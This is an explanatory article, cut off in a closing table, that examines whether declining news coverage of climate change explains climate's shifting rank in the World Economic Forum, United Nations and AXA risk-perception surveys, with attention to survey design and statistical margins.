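# Does media attention drive where climate ranks in surveys of global risks?

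## What it would mean for the news to drive a risk ranking

A risk perception survey records respondents' opinions of how serious or likely various dangers are. Several organisations regularly run such surveys among executives, officials, academics and other specialists, and publish the answers as a ranking. The best known is the Global Risks Perception Survey (GRPS), which the World Economic Forum runs for its Global Risks Report. The United Nations and the insurers AXA and Allianz also publish their own. Climate change, or a hazard it makes worse such as extreme weather, appears on these lists, and its position changes between editions. One possible reason is that respondents rate climate risks higher when newspapers and broadcasters cover them heavily, and lower when coverage declines.

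Climate has recently fallen in both news coverage and some risk rankings, as it might if news drove the rankings, but it remains first or second in others. Worldwide coverage of climate change fell by 14% in 2025, according to CU Boulder Today's *Climate change media coverage fell 14% in 2025*, and was 25% lower in the first eight months of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Media and Climate Change Observatory's *Windfall war profits* (2026). In the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), extreme weather fell from second to fourth among risks for the next two years but stayed first for the next ten. Climate change fell from fifth to sixth among business risks in Allianz (2026). Respondents to the United Nations survey still ranked inaction on climate change first among 28 risks. The experts in AXA's *Future Risks Report* (2026), who look five to ten years ahead,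 ranked climate change second, behind artificial intelligence.

So if thinner coverage lowered climate's ranking, it did so on some questions and hardly at all on others. Disasters also continued in 2025, the third-warmest year on record, with fires in Los Angeles and a European heatwave that killed more than 24,000 people. Sebastian Buckup, a managing director at the Forum, writes in *What the Global Risks Report 2026 really says* (2026) that new shocks are "competing for attention" in the short term. He could mean the attention of respondents or of editors, which are different claims.

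### The terms

A risk's rank can change even if nobody changes their mind about that risk. The World Economic Forum asks respondents to score the severity of each of 33 risks from 1 to 7, then orders its two-year and ten-year lists by average score. If two risks that ranked below a climate risk overtake it, the climate risk falls two places even if its own average stays the same.

Media attention means the volume of news coverage of a subject, usually measured by counting articles or broadcast segments. Grist, an American environmental news outlet, reported that *The New York Times* published 646 articles mentioning climate change or global warming in October 2021 and 221 in January 2026. Such a count doesn't measure tone, so an article mocking a climate policy adds as much to the total as one about a flooded town.

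Salience is how readily a subject comes to mind when a person has to judge or choose. If a friend asks what needs fixing in the house, someone whose kitchen tap began to drip this morning will mention the tap before the roof, even if the roof is in worse shape. Researchers who study the news also use the word for prominence on the page, as when Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) write of "the salience or prominence of issues" in *Agenda-Setting Research*. The distinction matters here because the question is whether prominence in the news makes a subject come to mind more readily.

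Salience affects how people judge risk through the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman give the example of a person who estimates the risk of heart attack in middle age by recalling cases among acquaintances. The habit is partly sensible because common things are generally easier to recall, but Tversky and Kahneman note in *Availability* (1973) that other factors also affect recall. In an illustration from Queen Mary University of London, a driver who has just seen a crash will temporarily think an accident is more likely, though the road is no more dangerous.

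Agenda setting is the influence of news coverage on which issues people regard as important, as distinct from what they think about them. The communication researchers Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw, who put the idea forward in 1972, argued that readers learn how much importance to attach to an issue from the amount of information in a story and its position. *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, by McCombs, lists cues in a newspaper that include the lead story, the rest of the front page and large headlines. A reader whose paper leads on hospital waiting lists every morning for a month may come to name health care as the country's biggest problem without changing their view of who should pay for it.

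These mechanisms fit some survey questions better than others. Availability affects how frequent or likely people think a risk is, and agenda setting affects how much priority they give it. Respondents make both judgements when they pick the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis this year. A severity score, however, rates the size of the harm, and a person can recall floods easily and think them frequent but still consider them a moderate danger to the world.

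### The claim as a counterfactual

To say that the news drives a climate ranking is to make a claim about a world that did not happen: with the same fires, floods and wars, but less coverage of climate change, respondents would have ranked climate risks differently. Write R(E, C) for the average rating that respondents would give a climate risk if events were E and coverage were C. Between year 0 and year 1 both change, and the published survey shows only the total:

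R(E₁, C₁) − R(E₀, C₀) = [R(E₁, C₁) − R(E₁, C₀)] + [R(E₁, C₀) − R(E₀, C₀)]

Only coverage differs in the left-hand bracket, which is therefore the news effect, and only events differ in the right-hand one. Both brackets include R(E₁, C₀), the rating that people would have given this year's events under last year's coverage. That combination never occurred, so nobody can calculate either bracket from the survey. Suppose a risk's average rating drops from 5.4 to 5.0. If respondents would have given 5.1 under last year's coverage, the news accounts for 0.1 of the drop and events for the other 0.3. Whether that 0.1 lowers the risk's rank depends on how close the other risks' ratings are.

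Most respondents learn about most disasters from the news. An executive in Frankfurt hears of a flood in Nepal because somebody reported it, so in a literal sense the coverage causes whatever worry follows. That influence is fairly harmless, since the ranking has changed in response to a real event. The narrower suspicion worth testing is that ratings follow changes in coverage that do not correspond to any change in the danger.

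Coverage does sometimes change for reasons unrelated to the risk. Max Boykoff, who leads the Media and Climate Change Observatory, told CU Boulder Today that newsroom cuts, limited space for competing stories and editors' sense that readers were tired of the subject may all have affected coverage in 2025. Covering Climate Now (2026), a journalists' organisation, described how *The Washington Post* gutted its climate team amid wider layoffs. Layoffs come close to a natural experiment, in which chance or outside timing changes coverage independently of the risk. Boykoff also mentioned the politicisation of climate science, but this is less useful as a natural experiment because a political mood that makes reporters hesitant may also make officials and executives hesitant.

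### What else could move the ranking

Real events could also explain why coverage and risk ratings rise together. A disaster can raise both, and anything that moves both in this way is a confounder, meaning that it makes one look like the cause of the other. A hard frost, for example, leads to more newspaper stories about burst pipes and more bookings for plumbers, but the bookings come from the burst pipes, not the stories. Allianz cites a quieter hurricane season in 2025 to explain why natural catastrophes fell from third to fifth on its list, though insured losses still reached $100 billion for the sixth year in a row.

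Governments and colleagues may also influence respondents. When a government drops a climate target, the officials and companies that deal with it talk about other things, and someone in those meetings may change their rating of climate risk without having read any news about the decision. The Forum draws its respondents from its own network of academics, businesses, governments and civil society groups, so they have many chances to influence one another.

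Climate can also fall in a ranking through displacement, when other risks rise above it. In the simplest version, nobody worries less about climate, but people worry more about other risks. A stronger version is the finite pool of worry, the hypothesis that concern about one danger falls when concern about another rises. Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2025* (2025) records that European experts put geopolitical instability above climate change, while experts worldwide did not. Either version could fit this result. But Europeans live near a war and also read a great deal about it, so news about the war could still have affected the ranking.

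Buckup offers a different kind of explanation, that respondents now see extreme weather as a present condition more than a future threat, so it loses ground on a list of coming crises. The GRPS results fit this rather badly. Extreme weather also lost ground on the question about 2026 itself, where a present condition should do well. Critical change to Earth systems, which few people experience as such, fell seven places on the two-year list.

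A ranking can also move because the question or the sample changed. For the 2026 edition the Forum renamed one of its 33 risks, and AXA added social fragmentation to its list, which immediately entered the experts' top ten. Even within one edition of the GRPS, the sample varies by question, with 1,302 people naming a top risk for the coming year and 1,105 rating severity.

Finally, the survey can influence the news. The Forum publishes its report in January, and journalists cover different parts of it. The headline of Eco-Business' *Geoeconomic conflict overshadows climate in WEF risk report* is about climate's fall in the short-term ranking, while that of Down To Earth's *Extreme weather events world's most severe long-term risk* is about extreme weather's first place in the long-term ranking. A weather site told readers in *Extreme weather events take the top spot on global risks in 2036*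 that the climate crisis will become the top risk by 2036, which presents a survey of opinion as a forecast.

Each explanation implies something that later evidence could confirm or contradict.

| Explanation | Climate's own severity score | Other signs |
|---|---|---|
| News coverage | Falls after coverage falls, even if disasters continue | Bigger moves over two years than over ten, on "name one risk" questions, and among people who follow the news closely |
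| Real events | Follows disasters and losses, whether or not newspapers report them | Respondents in the places hit move most |
| Governments or colleagues | Follows shifts in official positions | People in one country or profession move together, whatever they read |
| Other risks rise | Holds while the rank falls; with a finite pool of worry, falls whenever a big new danger appears | Climate recovers when the other danger passes |
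| Familiarity | Falls for hazards already present, holds for those still to come | The "coming year" question holds up better than the two-year one |
| Question or sample | Jumps in the year of the change | The jump vanishes among the same people answering the same question |
| Survey shapes the news | Does not respond to coverage | Coverage moves after publication, not before respondents answer |

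Several of these signs are weaker evidence than they seem. A news effect should be strongest in short-horizon answers, because this month's headlines seem more relevant to the next two years than to 2036. But a war that has just broken out really is more relevant to the next two years, so the events explanation predicts the same pattern. "Name one risk" questions have a similar defect. A respondent who thinks war has narrowly overtaken climate can still give climate the same 6 out of 7 as last year, but will no longer name it on the single-choice question, so displacement alone would produce a large fall in the share of respondents naming climate.

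Comparing regions does not show whether news drives the ranking either. The Media and Climate Change Observatory found that climate coverage in the European Union was 33% higher in August 2026 than a year earlier, while coverage fell in most other regions. But western Europe had also just had its hottest June and July on record, so if European respondents went on to rate climate higher than others did, the cause could be the heat rather than the coverage.

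Coverage can affect a ranking only if it appears before respondents answer. The Forum collected its answers between 12 August and 22 September 2025, so newspaper coverage in 2026 cannot have affected them. The 14% fall covers the whole of 2025, including three months after the survey closed. The strongest evidence would be a case in which coverage changed for some outside reason before respondents answered, the danger stayed the same, and the ratings then moved in the same direction as the coverage.

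### Whose judgement the news might change

Researchers have looked for such cases among three groups, which arguments about risk rankings often fail to distinguish. The public is the easiest to study and probably the most exposed, since most people have no other regular source on climate science. Surveyed experts and executives produce the rankings. They include the 4,345 experts in AXA's latest survey and the more than 11,000 business leaders who answer the World Economic Forum's separate Executive Opinion Survey on risks to their own countries. People who hold political power, such as ministers and legislators, overlap slightly with the experts because the Forum surveys some officials.

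Findings about the public may not carry over to experts. The two groups disagreed about the top risk in Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2026* (2026), where the public still ranked climate change first and experts did not. The news may matter less to a climate scientist or an insurer's catastrophe modeller, who has data that a newspaper reader lacks. But a GRPS respondent is given a list of 33 risks and can be expert in only a few, so a trade economist rating ecosystem collapse may rely on much the same newspapers as everyone else.

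Researchers mostly observe politicians' actions, which may not reveal how they judge a risk. A minister may send aid after a televised flood because voters saw the pictures, while privately thinking floods are exactly as dangerous as before. Coverage would then have changed a government's action without changing anyone's estimate of the risk, which is what survey respondents are asked to give.

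## How the surveys turn answers into a ranking

Survey organisers collect such estimates in different ways, and the choice of method affects the ranking. The GRPS of 2025–26, which the Forum used for its 2026 report, is a good example to follow from start to finish because the Forum published its questions, respondent counts and rules for discarding answers.

### Who answers the GRPS

Nobody has a list of the world's leaders from which to draw a random sample, so the World Economic Forum relies on its own network. It also thanks the Institute of Risk Management, a professional body, for support with the survey, which may mean the institute passed the survey on to its members.

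The Forum collected 1,564 responses over six weeks in August and September 2025 and kept 1,302. It kept only responses from people who spent at least two minutes on the survey and answered at least one question that wasn't about themselves. It also removed repeat submissions, identified by browser cookies, and unfinished responses that shared an IP address and personal details with a finished one. None of these checks tests whether a respondent knows anything about a given risk.

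In the preface to the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), managing director Saadia Zahidi calls the respondents "global leaders and experts". They included 495 people from business (38%), 312 from academia (24%), 169 from civil society, 129 from international organisations and 124 from government. By region, 37% were from Europe, 19% from North America and less than 6% from sub-Saharan Africa. Just over half were 50 or older. The Forum weights every respondent equally, so business people as a group have about four times as much influence on the global ranking as government officials.

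The Forum also records each person's area of expertise, but its published profile of the sample covers only gender, region, age and type of organisation. Readers therefore can't check how many of the 312 academics are climate scientists, or how many of the people rating climate had specialist knowledge to draw on besides the news.

### Two questions, two kinds of list

To rank risks for the coming year, the Forum asked respondents which of 33 risks was "most likely to present a material crisis on a global scale in 2026" and counted their choices. The two-year and ten-year rankings use the average severity scores described earlier. Respondents estimated each risk's "likely impact (severity)" on populations, the economy or environmental resources worldwide.

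Because each respondent chooses only one risk, a risk's share can fall simply because more people choose another. State-based armed conflict fell from first place with 23% in the previous year's survey to 14% in this one, while geoeconomic confrontation, such as sanctions and tariffs, rose to first with 18%. Some respondents may have thought war was as dangerous as before, but that a trade conflict was more likely to become the crisis of 2026.

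Unlike ranks, average scores can all rise in the same year. If every respondent adds half a point to every risk, the scores go up but the ranking stays the same. A risk can fall in rank just because others scored higher, so a fall in its score is more informative. In the 2026 edition, the two-year scores of all the environmental risks fell, so higher scores for other risks can't fully explain their decline in the ranking.

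The 1,105 people who rated severity include anyone who rated at least one risk over one period, so each average may be based on fewer people, and the number may differ between risks. Someone who skipped ecosystem collapse because they felt unsure about it doesn't affect its score.

The averages also lie close together. On the Forum's chart, all 33 risks fit within about half of the 1-to-7 scale, so neighbours are roughly a tenth of a point apart. The Forum doesn't publish how widely individual answers varied. If their standard deviation was 1.5, a plausible guess for a seven-point scale, a random sample of 1,105 would have a margin of error of about 0.09 either side of each average. Many neighbouring risks would then be hard to tell apart. A drop of one or two places would mean little, but critical change to Earth systems fell seven places over two years, which would be harder to dismiss.

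No item on the Forum's list is called climate change. Respondents worried about it can choose extreme weather events, which the Forum defines by loss of life, damage and financial loss, or critical change to Earth systems, which covers tipping points such as collapsing ice sheets and thawing permafrost. On the severity question, they can rate both highly. On the single-choice question, they have to pick one, so the climate vote is split between the 8% who named extreme weather and the 2% who named critical change to Earth systems. The Forum divides conflict in a similar way, which splits that vote too.

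### How few people it takes

Extreme weather came third in the 2026 tally with 8%, followed by societal polarisation and misinformation with 7% each. Eight per cent of 1,302 people is about 104 and 7% is about 91, a gap of 13. Because the Forum rounds its percentages, the true gap could be anywhere from 1 to 25. Using the estimates of 104 and 91, extreme weather would have finished fifth if ten of the people who named it had chosen differently, five naming polarisation and five misinformation.

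If the 1,302 were a random sample, the usual 95% margin of error for a share p would be

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.08 and n = 1,302, this comes to 1.5 percentage points either way. Comparing two options within one poll needs a slightly different formula, because a person who picks one can't pick the other:

1.96 × √((p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²)/n)

For shares of 8% and 7%, that gives a margin of 2.1 points, or about 27 people, which is twice the observed gap. So even a random sample of this size couldn't show that leaders in general put extreme weather above polarisation.

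The order means even less further down the list. The seven risks from 11th to 17th place were each chosen by 2% of respondents, or about 26 people. Critical change to Earth systems fell from seventh to 13th, but a few different answers could have moved it to either end of that group.

The GRPS sample isn't random, so these margins don't strictly apply. The formulas assume that every member of a population had a known chance of selection, but the Forum's connections determined who received the survey, and the recipients decided whether to answer. A trade lawyer who had spent the summer working on tariffs might have been more likely to reply than a glaciologist on fieldwork. A larger sample wouldn't correct this kind of error. The margins still give a rough minimum for the uncertainty, since a gap too small to trust in a random sample is no more reliable in this one.

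Extreme weather did come third among the 1,302 respondents, but these caveats are a reason to doubt any headline that attributes that ranking to the world's leaders.

### The fall from 14% to 8%

The World Economic Forum reports that the share naming extreme weather fell by six percentage points to 8% in 2025, which implies 14% in 2024. The World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2025* (2025) describes the 2024 survey, which had 909 usable responses out of 1,112. So about 127 of 909 respondents named extreme weather in 2024, and about 104 of 1,302 did in 2025.

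Treating both as random samples again, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.14 × 0.86/909 + 0.08 × 0.92/1,302) ≈ 0.014

or 1.4 points. The fall is more than four times as large, with a 95% range of roughly 3.3 to 8.7 points. Chance alone would produce such a difference less than once in 10,000 pairs of samples. Yet extreme weather slipped only one place in the tally, from second to third. A reader who looked only at the ranks would miss a loss of nearly half its share, and might then take its one-place lead over polarisation seriously.

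Even if the difference between the two surveys isn't due to chance, it doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, because the samples contained different people. At least 393 of the 1,302 respondents in the larger sample weren't in the smaller one, which had 909. Academics rose from 19% to 24% of the sample, government officials fell from 17% to 10%, and people under 40 fell from 31% to 23%. The change in age might matter because the Forum found that environmental risks were a prominent concern particularly among people under 30.

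The change in the sample's age mix can't matter very much, though. If people under 40 were 20 points more likely than older respondents to name extreme weather, which would be a very wide gap, cutting their share of the sample by eight points would lower the total by 1.6 points. The gap would have to be 75 points to produce the whole fall. A shift within the age groups is harder to rule out. If the larger sample brought in more trade specialists and fewer ecologists, the published profile would not show it.

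The survey dates also changed. The earlier survey ran from 2 September to 18 October 2024, when Hurricanes Helene and Milton both struck Florida, while the later one had closed by 22 September. Some of the six-point difference may therefore reflect when the Forum ran the surveys, but that wouldn't show whether the storms themselves or the coverage of them raised the earlier figure.

### Changes to the questions and the list

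The wording can't explain the fall from 14% to 8%, because the Forum used the same single-choice question and the same climate items in both years. The 66% who picked extreme weather for the 2024 report can't be compared with the 14% a year later, because respondents to the earlier survey could pick up to five risks from a separate list of 20. When people can pick five risks, one that almost everyone ranks third can lead the list, but a single-choice question counts only each person's greatest concern.

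The severity question is fairly new too. The encyclopaedia entry *Global Risks Report* describes earlier criteria that based a risk's magnitude on both likelihood and severity. Up to the 2021 edition, the Forum asked respondents to rate likelihood and impact separately and plotted one against the other. It then dropped the separate likelihood rating. It also renamed the climate items more than once.

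| Edition | Main rating question | Climate items |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Likelihood and impact, separately, over ten years | Extreme weather; climate action failure |
| 2022 | The most severe risks over ten years | Extreme weather; climate action failure |
| 2023 | Severity from 1 to 7, over two and ten years | Natural disasters and extreme weather events; failure to mitigate climate change; failure of climate-change adaptation |
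| 2024 to 2026 | Severity from 1 to 7, over two and ten years | Extreme weather events; critical change to Earth systems |

These changes alter what respondents are asked to rate. "Climate action failure" describes governments and companies not doing enough, so a respondent might rate it highly after a disappointing summit. "Critical change to Earth systems" describes a physical process, which the summit doesn't change. A long-run chart that treats the two as one climate risk would combine answers to different questions. The 2023 edition also put earthquakes and storms into a single item, and the Forum has since separated them.

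Changes to other items can also affect climate's rank, because a broader item can collect more votes and a narrower one fewer. For the 2025 report, the Forum split inequality from lack of economic opportunity, added online harms, and moved cybercrime from the cyber item to the crime item. It also merged terrorism into armed conflict, which came first in the tally for the coming year, nine points ahead of extreme weather. The merger may explain some of that lead, though terrorism would have had to attract many votes to account for much of it.

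### The United Nations and AXA surveys

The two other large surveys differ from the GRPS in whom they reach and what they ask.

| | World Economic Forum | United Nations | AXA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest respondents | 1,302 people, mostly from the Forum's network | About 1,300 stakeholders in 155 countries | 4,345 experts and, separately, 24,000 members of the public |
| Dates | Answers from 12 August to 22 September 2025 | Report published 15 September 2026 | Report published October 2026; the previous survey ran from 14 May to 19 June 2025 |
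| Risks listed | 33 | 28 | 20 |
| Task | Name one risk for the coming year; rate severity over two and ten years | Rate likelihood, severity, timing and preparedness | Rank risks by potential impact on society |
| Climate items | Extreme weather; critical change to Earth systems | Climate change inaction | Climate change |

The United Nations has run its survey twice. More than 1,100 people in 136 countries answered the first, in 2024, for the *Global Risk Report*. The 2026 respondents came from government, business, civil society and the UN system. According to Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026), they rated how likely and how severe each risk was, how soon it might arrive and how ready multilateral institutions were to handle it. They also said what helps or hinders a response.

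These ratings produce several rankings. In the first edition, the United Nations defined a risk's "importance" as a combination of perceived likelihood and severity, so a risk had to score well on both to reach the top. Risks are also ranked separately by imminence, and journalists can easily confuse the two rankings. allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (2026), a republished UN news story, says large-scale war "climbed 16 places up the rankings". Xinhua specifies that this was the imminence ranking. Climate change inaction kept first place for importance, but someone who read only the allAfrica story could easily conclude that war had overtaken it.

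The figure for war also needs care, because reports describe it differently. According to allAfrica, 36% of respondents thought the effects of a large-scale war could reach a significant share of humanity within a year. According to Xinhua and the UN's own summary, 36% expected such a war within a year. A respondent might well think this could happen without expecting it to.

AXA's survey, which the polling company Ipsos conducts online, treats experts and the public separately. For the 2025 edition, each person ranked their top ten risks by potential impact on society over the next five to ten years. AXA's *Future Risks Report 2025* (2025) describes the experts as "insurance experts, drawn from AXA and its professional networks". According to Ipsos, 82% of the 3,595 experts worked at AXA itself, mainly in risk management, and most of the others worked in financial services. The expert ranking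 therefore largely reflects the views of one company's staff, who know a lot about insured losses but receive the same internal briefings and presumably share the company's view of the market. If their answers change in the same direction, the cause could be something inside the company.

The public sample has a sounder statistical basis because Ipsos matched it to each country's population by age, gender and occupation. But for 2025 Ipsos added Türkiye, Egypt, Ireland and Brazil and removed Australia, and it warned that comparisons with 2024 must take this into account. The list of risks also shrank, from 25 in 2025 to 20 in 2026. That year, artificial intelligence rose from fourth to first among the experts and pushed climate change into second place. Some of that rise could come from the shorter list, since dropping or merging risks redistributes people's choices, although 54% of the experts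 who put AI among their top risks also called it a rapidly emerging one.

The AXA and United Nations surveys each have a single climate item, which helps climate's ranking. An AXA respondent alarmed by floods and melting permafrost can express both worries by choosing that item. When climate ranks higher in either survey than in the GRPS, part of the difference may come from how the organisers divided the subject into items.

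### Where salience can enter

Of all these questions, the Forum's, which allows only one choice, is the most open to influence from whatever is already on a person's mind. A respondent who finds war, tariffs and extreme weather about equally threatening must still name one, and something as small as a headline from that morning or a phone call from a supplier could decide which.

Haste would make this worse, because people in a hurry have less chance to correct a first impression. Anyone who rated all 33 risks over both periods gave 66 scores. Someone who finished in the two-minute minimum would have spent less than two seconds on each score, even if they spent no time on the other questions. Presumably few people went that fast, but the Forum doesn't give a typical completion time in its account of its method.

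The World Economic Forum's severity scale runs from 1 (low) to 7 (high) but doesn't tie any point to a number of deaths or a sum of money, so respondents have little to check their impressions against. One respondent's 5 may be another's 6. A consistent difference like this doesn't affect the ranking if each person rates every risk by the same standard. But it can distort the ranking if a person's standard shifts between risks, as it might if they give higher scores to dangers they can picture and leave the rest around the middle.

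Respondents also seem to mix likelihood into their severity scores. Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards came 28th of 33 over two years, while pollution came ninth. It is hard to see how a nuclear release could rank 19 places below pollution if people had rated only the harm it would do. Many probably gave it a lower score because they thought it unlikely, and the phrase "likely impact" in the question encourages that reading. The availability heuristic could therefore affect the severity scores as well as the tally, which matters for the news hypothesis.

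The World Economic Forum asks respondents to score risks out of 7 and doesn't collect probabilities, so nobody can check the scores against later events. If respondents had instead put a 10% or 40% chance on a defined weather disaster in 2026, an analyst could later compare the forecasts with what happened and see whether heavy media coverage had led people to overestimate the risk.

Other features of the surveys limit the effect of salience, and the fixed list is probably the most important. If the Forum asked people what worried them without giving them a list, they would have to recall dangers themselves, and recent news would strongly influence their answers. With 33 risks on the page, a respondent sees ecosystem collapse whether or not any newspaper has mentioned it lately. The severity question goes further by asking for a score for every risk. AXA's request for ten ranked risks also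 limits the effect, but less strongly, because a new war can push climate from first to second on someone's list without removing it.

The ten-year question should also help. Geoeconomic confrontation ranked first over two years but 19th over ten, and it was the only risk whose severity respondents expected to ease, so they evidently didn't assume the year's biggest story would stay as important. Extreme weather kept first place on the ten-year list, but this doesn't prove that media coverage has no influence on ten-year answers. Years of climate reporting may have convinced people that warming is the great long-term danger, and one year of sparse coverage would barely change such a settled belief.

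## Climate rankings and news coverage compared, by year and by risk

Sparse news coverage may have to last several years before it changes a settled belief much. The World Economic Forum has published a Global Risks Report every year since 2006, and counts of the world's climate stories go back to 2004, so the two records overlap for about twenty years. Since 2021, climate coverage has fallen and extreme weather has slipped down the Forum's two-year list. The two records match much less well in earlier years, and news coverage does not easily explain the rankings of risks other than climate.

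### What the coverage figures count

The figures come from the Media and Climate Change Observatory (MeCCO), a group of 30 researchers led from the University of Colorado Boulder. They monitor 131 newspaper, radio and television sources in 59 countries, according to MeCCO's *A Review of Media Coverage of Climate Change and Global Warming* (2025). They count items in 14 languages that mention climate change or global warming. The worldwide monthly totals cover newspapers in seven regions and start in January 2004.

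By this measure, coverage peaked in 2021. In 2025 it was 14% lower than in 2024 and 38% below the peak. MeCCO ranks the 2025 total as the tenth-highest in 22 years. If 2021 is set to 100, coverage was about 72 in 2024 (62 divided by 0.86) and 62 in 2025, so about three-quarters of the decline had happened by 2024.

Coverage fell further in 2026, though the gap with 2025 has been narrowing. Coverage from January to May was 35% lower than in the same months of 2025, according to MeCCO's *We live in troubled times* (2026). The drop was just under 32% for January to June, according to MeCCO's *It reads like satire* (2026), and 25% for January to August. In August alone, coverage was only 2% lower than a year earlier. If the last four months of 2026 match those of 2025, coverage for the year will be roughly half the 2021 level.

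The regional figures for August 2026 need more caution. For each of North America, Latin America, Asia and Africa, MeCCO reports the same fall in coverage from the month before as from the year before, so one set of figures is probably a copying error.

A count of climate stories also misses many stories about the weather. Nearly two-thirds of UK newspaper articles about wildfires didn't mention climate change, and neither did nearly three-quarters of those about a record-breaking June heatwave, according to *Wildfires*, an analysis by the Energy and Climate Intelligence Unit (ECIU), a British think tank. A search for climate terms would have found only about a quarter of the heatwave articles, but the rest would also have brought extreme weather to mind for a reader scoring that risk in the GRPS.

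Politics also affects the count. North American coverage rose 74% between December 2024 and January 2025, which MeCCO attributes largely to the Los Angeles fires and the incoming Trump administration's plans for climate policy. A story about either counts the same, although the fires bear directly on how dangerous extreme weather is and the change of government does so only indirectly.

### Twenty years of rankings beside the coverage

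In the Forum's early editions, respondents worried most about the economy. A collapse in asset prices ranked first for both likelihood and impact in the 2008, 2009 and 2010 reports, and a fiscal crisis or a failure of the financial system ranked first for impact from 2011 to 2014. Newspapers also covered climate heavily in the late 2000s. MeCCO ranks 2007 fifth, 2009 sixth and 2008 ninth for climate coverage, all ahead of 2025. The financial crisis is the obvious reason climate didn't top the rankings despite this coverage.

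Climate's rise in the rankings came later, and it began when there was less climate news. Extreme weather ranked first for likelihood in every edition from 2017 to 2021, and in the 2020 report environmental risks took all five top places for likelihood for the first time. Buckup writes that environmental risks have dominated the ten-year outlook since 2017. Respondents answered the surveys for the 2017, 2018 and 2019 reports the year before each report, and none of those survey years is in MeCCO's top ten for climate coverage. They ranked extreme weather first all three times, though each year had less climate coverage than 2025, when extreme weather lost ground.

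News coverage could still explain climate's rank if people respond more to whether a subject is gaining or losing prominence than to the number of stories about it. The journalist Chris Mooney, quoted by MeCCO, describes a major rise in coverage in leading US newspapers from roughly 2015 to 2021. Coverage and climate's rank would then have risen and fallen together. But the years of rising coverage also included the Paris Agreement and hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria, which struck in August and September 2017, close to when respondents answered the survey for the 2018 report. Either the agreement or the hurricanes could have raised both concern and coverage.

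The recent record seems to support the news explanation more. The table combines MeCCO's ranking of years with two-year results from the World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026) and the Forum's annual reports.

| Report | Year of survey | Climate coverage that year, out of 22 | Extreme weather, two-year list | First on the two-year list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
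| 2022 | 2021 | 1st | 1st | Extreme weather |
| 2023 | 2022 | 2nd | 2nd, in one item with natural disasters | Cost-of-living crisis |
| 2024 | 2023 | 3rd | 2nd | Misinformation and disinformation |
| 2025 | 2024 | 7th | 2nd | Misinformation and disinformation |
| 2026 | 2025 | 10th | 4th | Geoeconomic confrontation |

Extreme weather never gained a place while coverage was falling, but anything else that moved steadily in one direction from 2021 to 2025 would match its decline equally closely. The match with coverage appears to meet the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, because a first place, three second places and a fourth can occur in 20 different orders, and only one of them fits the coverage ranking this closely.

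The 2022 result isn't really comparable with the others either, because that report based its two-year list on a question about when each risk would become a critical threat to the world, not on severity scores. In the four editions that used scores, extreme weather came second three times and then fourth, so the pattern depends on a single change. Coverage had already dropped from second place to seventh between 2022 and 2024, but extreme weather did not fall in the rankings over that period.

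That single change went beyond rank, since the two-year severity scores of all the environmental risks fell in the 2026 report. The lower scores did not simply reflect greater optimism, because half of respondents expected a turbulent or stormy two years for the world, up 14 percentage points from the year before, according to the World Economic Forum.

In the 2026 ranking of risks over the next ten years, the top three were all environmental: extreme weather, biodiversity loss and ecosystem collapse, and critical change to Earth systems. Down To Earth notes that extreme weather has led this list for three years in a row, a period in which coverage fell from third to tenth place. Nearly three-quarters of respondents also expected a turbulent or stormy decade for the environment, a more pessimistic outlook than for any other category of risk. The rankings show no sign that four years of declining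 coverage have weakened the belief that climate is the main long-term danger.

### Coverage in the weeks before people answered

Annual totals of news coverage are a poor guide to what respondents had read, because UN climate conferences usually take place after the survey has closed. In 2021, coverage in many regions was highest around the Glasgow conference in November. The Forum stopped collecting answers for the 2022 report in October, so stories from the conference itself can't have helped to put extreme weather first.

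The monthly figures are a better test of the drop in the 2026 report. Worldwide coverage in August 2025 was 25% lower than in August 2024, according to MeCCO's *Media and Climate Change Observatory Monthly Summary* (2025). Coverage in September was 22% higher than in August but still 16% lower than in September 2024, according to MeCCO's *In front of drowning nations* (2025).

The 2024 survey didn't open until September, so the August figures aren't directly comparable. If coverage in September 2024 is set to 100, it was 84 in September 2025 and about 69 (84/1.22) in August 2025. The 2025 survey was open for 20 days in August and 22 in September. Assuming newspapers spread their stories evenly through each month, daily coverage while the 2025 survey was open was about 24% below its September 2024 level.

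The true gap may be wider, because the September total includes some of the month's biggest climate stories, which broke after the survey closed on 22 September and cannot have influenced the answers. President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 23 September that climate change was a "con job", and China announced its new emissions target the next day.

Coverage fell when the news explanation would predict, and by more than the annual figure of 14% suggests. This is the best evidence for that explanation in the yearly record, but the Florida hurricanes of 2024 weaken it because they gave respondents a reason to rate extreme weather highly regardless of newspaper coverage.

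Climate coverage in 2025 was still fairly high by longer-term standards, with the eighth-highest August and ninth-highest September in 22 years. Coverage had also risen between June and July in six of the seven regions, including by 14% in the European Union and 18% in North America (MeCCO, 2025). The news explanation works only if people responded to the decline from the previous year rather than to the amount they had recently read or the increase just before the survey opened.

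Comparing groups of respondents might help, since academics who study the climate rely less on newspapers. According to the World Economic Forum, extreme weather fell in the rankings across the groups it surveyed, and no group kept biodiversity loss in its two-year top ten. Such a general decline suggests a cause that affected academics, officials and executives alike, which could be news coverage but could also be a trade war. The ranks also don't show whether the academics' scores fell less than the executives' did, which would be a more useful comparison.

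The Forum's next report, due in January 2027, could offer a cleaner test. If the Forum again ran its survey in August and September, respondents answered when monthly coverage was almost level with the year before but the total for the year was still about a quarter lower. Extreme weather's score would stay about the same if recent headlines influence respondents, and would fall if the whole year's news does. Europe's record heat in the summer of 2026 could raise the score in either case.

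### The United Nations and AXA results

News coverage of climate fell more between the United Nations surveys of 2024 and 2026 than between two consecutive editions of the GRPS. By MeCCO's count, newspapers published about a third fewer climate stories in the first eight months of 2026 than in the same months of 2024. Climate change inaction still ranked first of 28 risks for importance, which the UN measures by combining likelihood and severity. The UN reports that environmental risks as a group became only slightly less important to respondents.

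Most of the larger movements seem to concern imminence instead.

| Risk | Change between 2024 and 2026 | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change inaction | Still first of 28 | Importance |
| Environmental risks as a group | Slightly lower | Importance |
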